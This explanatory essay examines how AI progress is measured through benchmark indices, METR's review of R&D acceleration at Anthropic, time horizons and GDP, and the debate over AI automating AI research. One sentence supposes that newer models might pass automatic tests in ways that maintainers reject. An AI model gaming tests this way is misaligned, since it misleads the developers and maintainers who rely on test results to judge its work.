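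The model's results for 2030 depend heavily on assumptions about the next few years. In its three scenarios, US output is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some thought the most modest scenario understates what the data already show, while others thought the most extreme one was better read as a thought experiment.

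These economy-wide figures have little to do with choosing presents. O*NET lists the tasks of paid jobs, and Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI at home because most of what households do for themselves isn't counted in GDP. For example, if the aunt makes her nephew a game and saves the money she would have spent on a present, that year's GDP is slightly lower.

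## Judging overall AI progress from uneven gains

The figures so far describe how much AI helps people at a given time, not how fast AI itself is improving. AI progress isn't a single quantity that can be measured directly, so researchers have to choose tasks, score AI models on them and combine the scores, and each choice affects the result.

### What goes into an index

Researchers usually score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and often combine several benchmarks into an index. Suppose an index covers fixing bugs, which automatic tests mark out of 100, and choosing presents, which the recipients mark out of 100.

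| Task | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 20 | 35 | 65 |
| Choosing presents | 40 | 45 | 50 |

The score for bugs rose twice as much in the second year as in the first (30 points against 15), while the score for presents rose by 5 points both times. How much the index as a whole sped up depends on the weights:

| Weight on presents | Rise in first year | Rise in second year | Pace compared with the year before |
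|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 30 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 10 | 17.5 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 7 | 10 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

A software company might reasonably use the first row and a household the third, since none of the rows is the true pace. The figures also depend on the units. With the same models and the same presents, if recipients had used more of the scale, so that the presents gained 10 points a year instead of 5, the second row would show 1.6 instead of 1.75.

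Real indices look much more like the first row because bug fixes are much quicker to mark than choices of gift. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for mechanical marking biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. This bias probably makes progress look faster than it is, because clear-cut tasks are also easier to train models on, so the tasks missing from an index are likely improving more slowly.

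Benchmarks also wear out. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon score close to full marks, someone writes a harder test, and nobody can compare its scores with the old ones. Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that they fit the known scores as well as possible:

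expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of capability gives 73%, two give 88% and three give 95%. The first extra unit adds 23 points and the third only 7, so a model can keep improving steadily while its score barely moves. The formula accounts for this, and it can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. However, it can't account for skills that none of the benchmarks cover.

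Even among tasks that are easy to mark, measured progress depends on which tasks are chosen. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, and the two don't match. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation, but guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress on hard maths has more influence on Epoch's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

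### METR's review of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. They saw scores for unreleased models and other internal data, and held about 15 interviews. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

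| Basis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

A pace of 2 means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. It doesn't mean the models are twice as capable, or that people who use them finish their work in half the time.

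The interval for the main analysis is too narrow because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. These gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure with all developers' models may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looked smaller than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

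METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's published 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

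METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace went from 1 to 2, it would have reached about 1.2 without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's own staff disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

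### Why 12 times faster isn't 12 times the progress

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much larger figure from Anthropic's staff for their own work. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence. They come from informal Slack polls in which people voted by adding an emoji. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's two reasons: people put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person isn't the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

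The second reason would apply even if every answer were correct. Suppose a better model takes 100 days to produce, 50 of staff work and 50 of waiting for experiments and training runs. If staff work 12 times as fast, their 50 days shrink to about 4 and the total falls to 54, so the company improves its models only about 1.8 times as fast. The real division of time isn't public, and this example's match with METR's estimate isn't evidence that 12 is right.

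There are good reasons to think the Anthropic staff's estimate of their gains is too high. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their gains, and Anthropic's staff may have done the same. They may also have been thinking of gains on tasks they would previously have skipped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Someone who tests 12 ideas in the time one used to take may well feel 12 times as productive, but the 11 extra ideas were presumably less promising.

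### Easily checked tasks and missing evidence

METR also warns that its main estimate may be too high because Anthropic's index concentrates on verifiable tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, describe the concern that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and which neither a program nor a language model can easily grade. In the invented index, METR's figure belongs in the first row, and nobody has the data for the other rows.

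Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. For example, a small gain in reliability may add little to a benchmark score but let people hand over a job they previously had to supervise.

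Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. That judgement deserves more weight than the polls do, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and its staff saw the redacted evidence. But even they found that much of the evidence could be read in several ways.

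### Timing tasks instead of counting points

METR's best-known measure of progress uses time instead of test scores. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. This puts very different tasks on one scale. The first version, published in 2025, combined small steps in software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds with research problems that take experts eight hours.

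The scale works best where longer tasks are also harder. That's roughly true of programming, but people can spend five minutes or a whole weekend choosing the same present. An AI that picks one from a shop's catalogue hasn't completed a "weekend-long task" just because the giver would have spent a weekend deciding.

METR's own tasks also varied in how closely they resembled ordinary work. In the 2025 study, METR rated its tasks for "messiness" and compared the messier half with the rest. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have treated this as its main result. That is a fair complaint about how good the models were, but a weaker one about how fast they were improving, since METR saw no sign that progress was slower on the messier tasks.

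The same distinction applies to another METR finding. According to its *Notes*, METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a model's score on such tests rises from 40% to 80%, and maintainers would accept half of the passing changes each time. The share of usable changes then rises from 20% to 40%, which is half the score each time but doubles just as the score does. The score would misstate the pace of improvement only if the accepted fraction changed, for instance because newer models learned to pass tests in ways that maintainers dislike.

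### The newest results on open-ended tasks

METR has since added harder and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

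Two of the new tasks show the difference. In one, models designed evaluations of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is like choosing a present, in that the designer has to know what particular researchers already have, what they would trust and what they would find interesting, and those researchers decide whether it is any good. Counting the useful evaluations that models design is a crude measure of progress, because the count would stay at zero if models went from hopeless ideas to nearly useful ones within a year. Ratings out of ten, from researchers who don't know whether a person or a model designed each evaluation, would show that improvement much sooner.

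Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He also said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### Profiles and trials of real work

Researchers can avoid arguing about weights by reporting the scores separately. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed that researchers describe AI systems by profiles of uneven ability. For the invented index, the profile would be its first table, with one row for bugs and one for presents. Readers could then apply their own weights, and a company choosing a coding agent could ignore the row for presents.

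Profiles make it harder to hide a weak area behind a good average, but they don't remove the bias towards tasks that are easy to mark, because someone still has to fill in each row. A profile with thirty rows for code and one for "everyday decisions" could give a reader much the same impression as a biased index. People deciding general questions, such as whether AI is advancing fast enough to need new laws, will also combine the rows in their heads, with weights that nobody can inspect.

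Benchmark tasks come with instructions and everything needed to solve them, but real work often begins with someone finding out what the job is. Trials on real work tasks, which Epoch AI has also pursued, can include that step if they use jobs that people actually have to do and let those people judge the results.

AI companies can also judge progress from their own employees' work. Naam compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks, including those in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The tasks that AI could complete were much shorter than the forecasts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

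This is some of the best evidence that benchmarks exaggerate progress, but real work also has a selection effect. When a new model arrives, employees are likely to give it jobs that the old one couldn't do, and to explain those jobs less carefully because they trust it more. Its success rate can then stay flat even if the model is better. A company could correct for this by giving the old and new models the same sample of real jobs. Naam's comparison also largely leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't released similarly detailed data, so the comparison can't show whether METR's estimate is too high.

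None of these methods yet measures how well AI picks gifts. A few hundred recipients could rate suggestions from old and new models without knowing which model made each one, and that would be enough to tell a large improvement from none.

### What GDP leaves out

Economic statistics don't fully avoid the problem of weights, even though market prices supply them. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the value of what an economy produces, mostly at the prices people pay. It leaves out unpaid work at home, such as the aunt choosing a game for her nephew, so faster gift shopping doesn't directly raise it.

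Suppose AI saves 100 million American households three hours a year each on choosing presents. At $20 an hour, those 300 million hours are worth $6 billion to them. GDP rises if they use the time for paid work, but doesn't change if they watch television or play with their children. GDP also rises if a chatbot's suggestions lead them to buy more expensive presents, even if the recipients don't like them any better.

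Counting the $6 billion wouldn't change the total much, as it is about 0.02% of US GDP. The omission matters more across all the unpaid tasks AI might help with, such as planning meals, filling in forms or fixing a tap.

Some programming has the same problem. If a volunteer uses an agent to fix a bug in a free program in one hour instead of three, GDP doesn't directly record the two hours saved or the benefit to the program's users. In a company, an employee's saved time raises measured productivity only if the company produces more or pays for fewer hours. The companies Chen and Stratton studied wrote much more code without completing significantly more features, so even a large speedup in coding might hardly show up in their sales.

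AI's effect on the whole economy so far is probably small. Korinek and colleagues' assumptions for mid-2026 imply a 0.5% gain in output, which is a modelled estimate rather than an official statistic. That is roughly a quarter of a normal year's productivity growth and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. AI models could still be improving rapidly, because the gain also depends on how many people use them and for which parts of their work.

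### Coding as an early sign of wider gains

The dispute over how to judge uneven progress is mainly about AI research. Paleka argues that better coding agents help AI companies build their next models, and those models might then improve at everything else. On this view, coding should count for much more than its share of people's time suggests.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adopted a version of this view in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where, as in programming, a computer can often check the answer.

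Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sets out the feedback loop in three steps, which makes it easier to see what the evidence supports:

1. Better models do more of the labour of AI research.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models, and the loop starts again.

Davidson thinks METR's review is strong evidence for the first step, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in useful labour. As a result, he expects full automation of AI research sooner. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because there may not be enough computing power for experiments. He also finds the third step somewhat stronger than he had thought, because part of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier to make, for example through reinforcement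 learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

Weak-link models, such as those of the economist Charles Jones, give economists a standard reason to doubt that the loop will run fast. In these models, a process depends heavily on its worst-performing steps, so large gains elsewhere add little. Amdahl's law is the extreme case, where every step is essential.

METR's estimate limits how severe the bottleneck can be. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.67, then under Amdahl's law the steps that AI hasn't shortened originally took up at most 60% of the time. Davidson similarly argues that a doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but not the view that computing power will become the limit later.

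The earlier example of a model that takes 100 days shows how that could happen. Once staff work 12 times as fast, waiting takes up 50 of the remaining 54 days. Doubling the staff's speed again would save only two more days and raise the overall speedup factor from about 1.8 to 1.9. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to reduce the waiting, perhaps by choosing better experiments or by getting the same answer from smaller ones. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its understanding of them changed several times during the review, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

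### The case for slower steps setting the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect changes in people and organisations to determine how soon AI affects everyone else.

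That argument would hold even if Patel were right about the models. A company with a far better coding agent still has to decide what to build and persuade customers to use it, and a family would have to decide how much of its private life to show a better shopping assistant. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore wouldn't expect to learn much from an index's pace about how fast things are changing outside AI companies.

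The researcher Ege Erdil also expects the models to take longer. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the improvement of AI, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. A 20% chance is still large enough that someone planning for the next few years might prepare for much the same things whether they agreed with Patel or with Erdil.

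METR's results from November fit both positions so far. Anthropic's pace doubled, as Patel would expect if coding speeds up AI research. The failure to design a single useful evaluation is what Kapoor and his co-authors would expect if judgement lags behind. It is hard to know how much that failure should count against the doubling, because choosing what to investigate is part of AI research, but Anthropic's pace doubled while people still made most of those choices.

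### What would count against each view

Patel's view would look much weaker if Anthropic's pace stayed at about twice its old level through 2027, or fell back, while its coding agents kept improving and its staff used them more. That would suggest that the steps AI doesn't speed up were now limiting the pace. Patel's view would also look weaker if coding scores kept rising for another two years and researchers still had no use for the evaluations that models design.

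The bottleneck argument would be much weaker if the pace of progress rose to four or five times the old one without faster growth in computing power. Some steps might still hold research back, but much less than the argument requires. If that happened by the end of 2027, Erdil should give an intelligence explosion before 2029 more than a 20% chance, though one outcome can't prove a probability wrong.

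Kapoor and his co-authors make two claims that need different evidence. If experts in blind comparisons began to prefer models' research ideas to those of good human researchers, the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks would be closing. If companies began to complete far more features within months of getting a new model, with the same teams and approval process, organisational change would matter less than Kapoor and his co-authors expect.

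Researchers could repeat a blind trial of gift choices every Christmas, using the newest models and giving them the same kind of information about each recipient. If the ratings rose quickly even though no developer had trained its models to choose gifts, that would be good evidence that progress in coding and AI research carries over to everyday judgement. If the ratings stayed flat for several years while coding scores rose, that would be good evidence that it doesn't.
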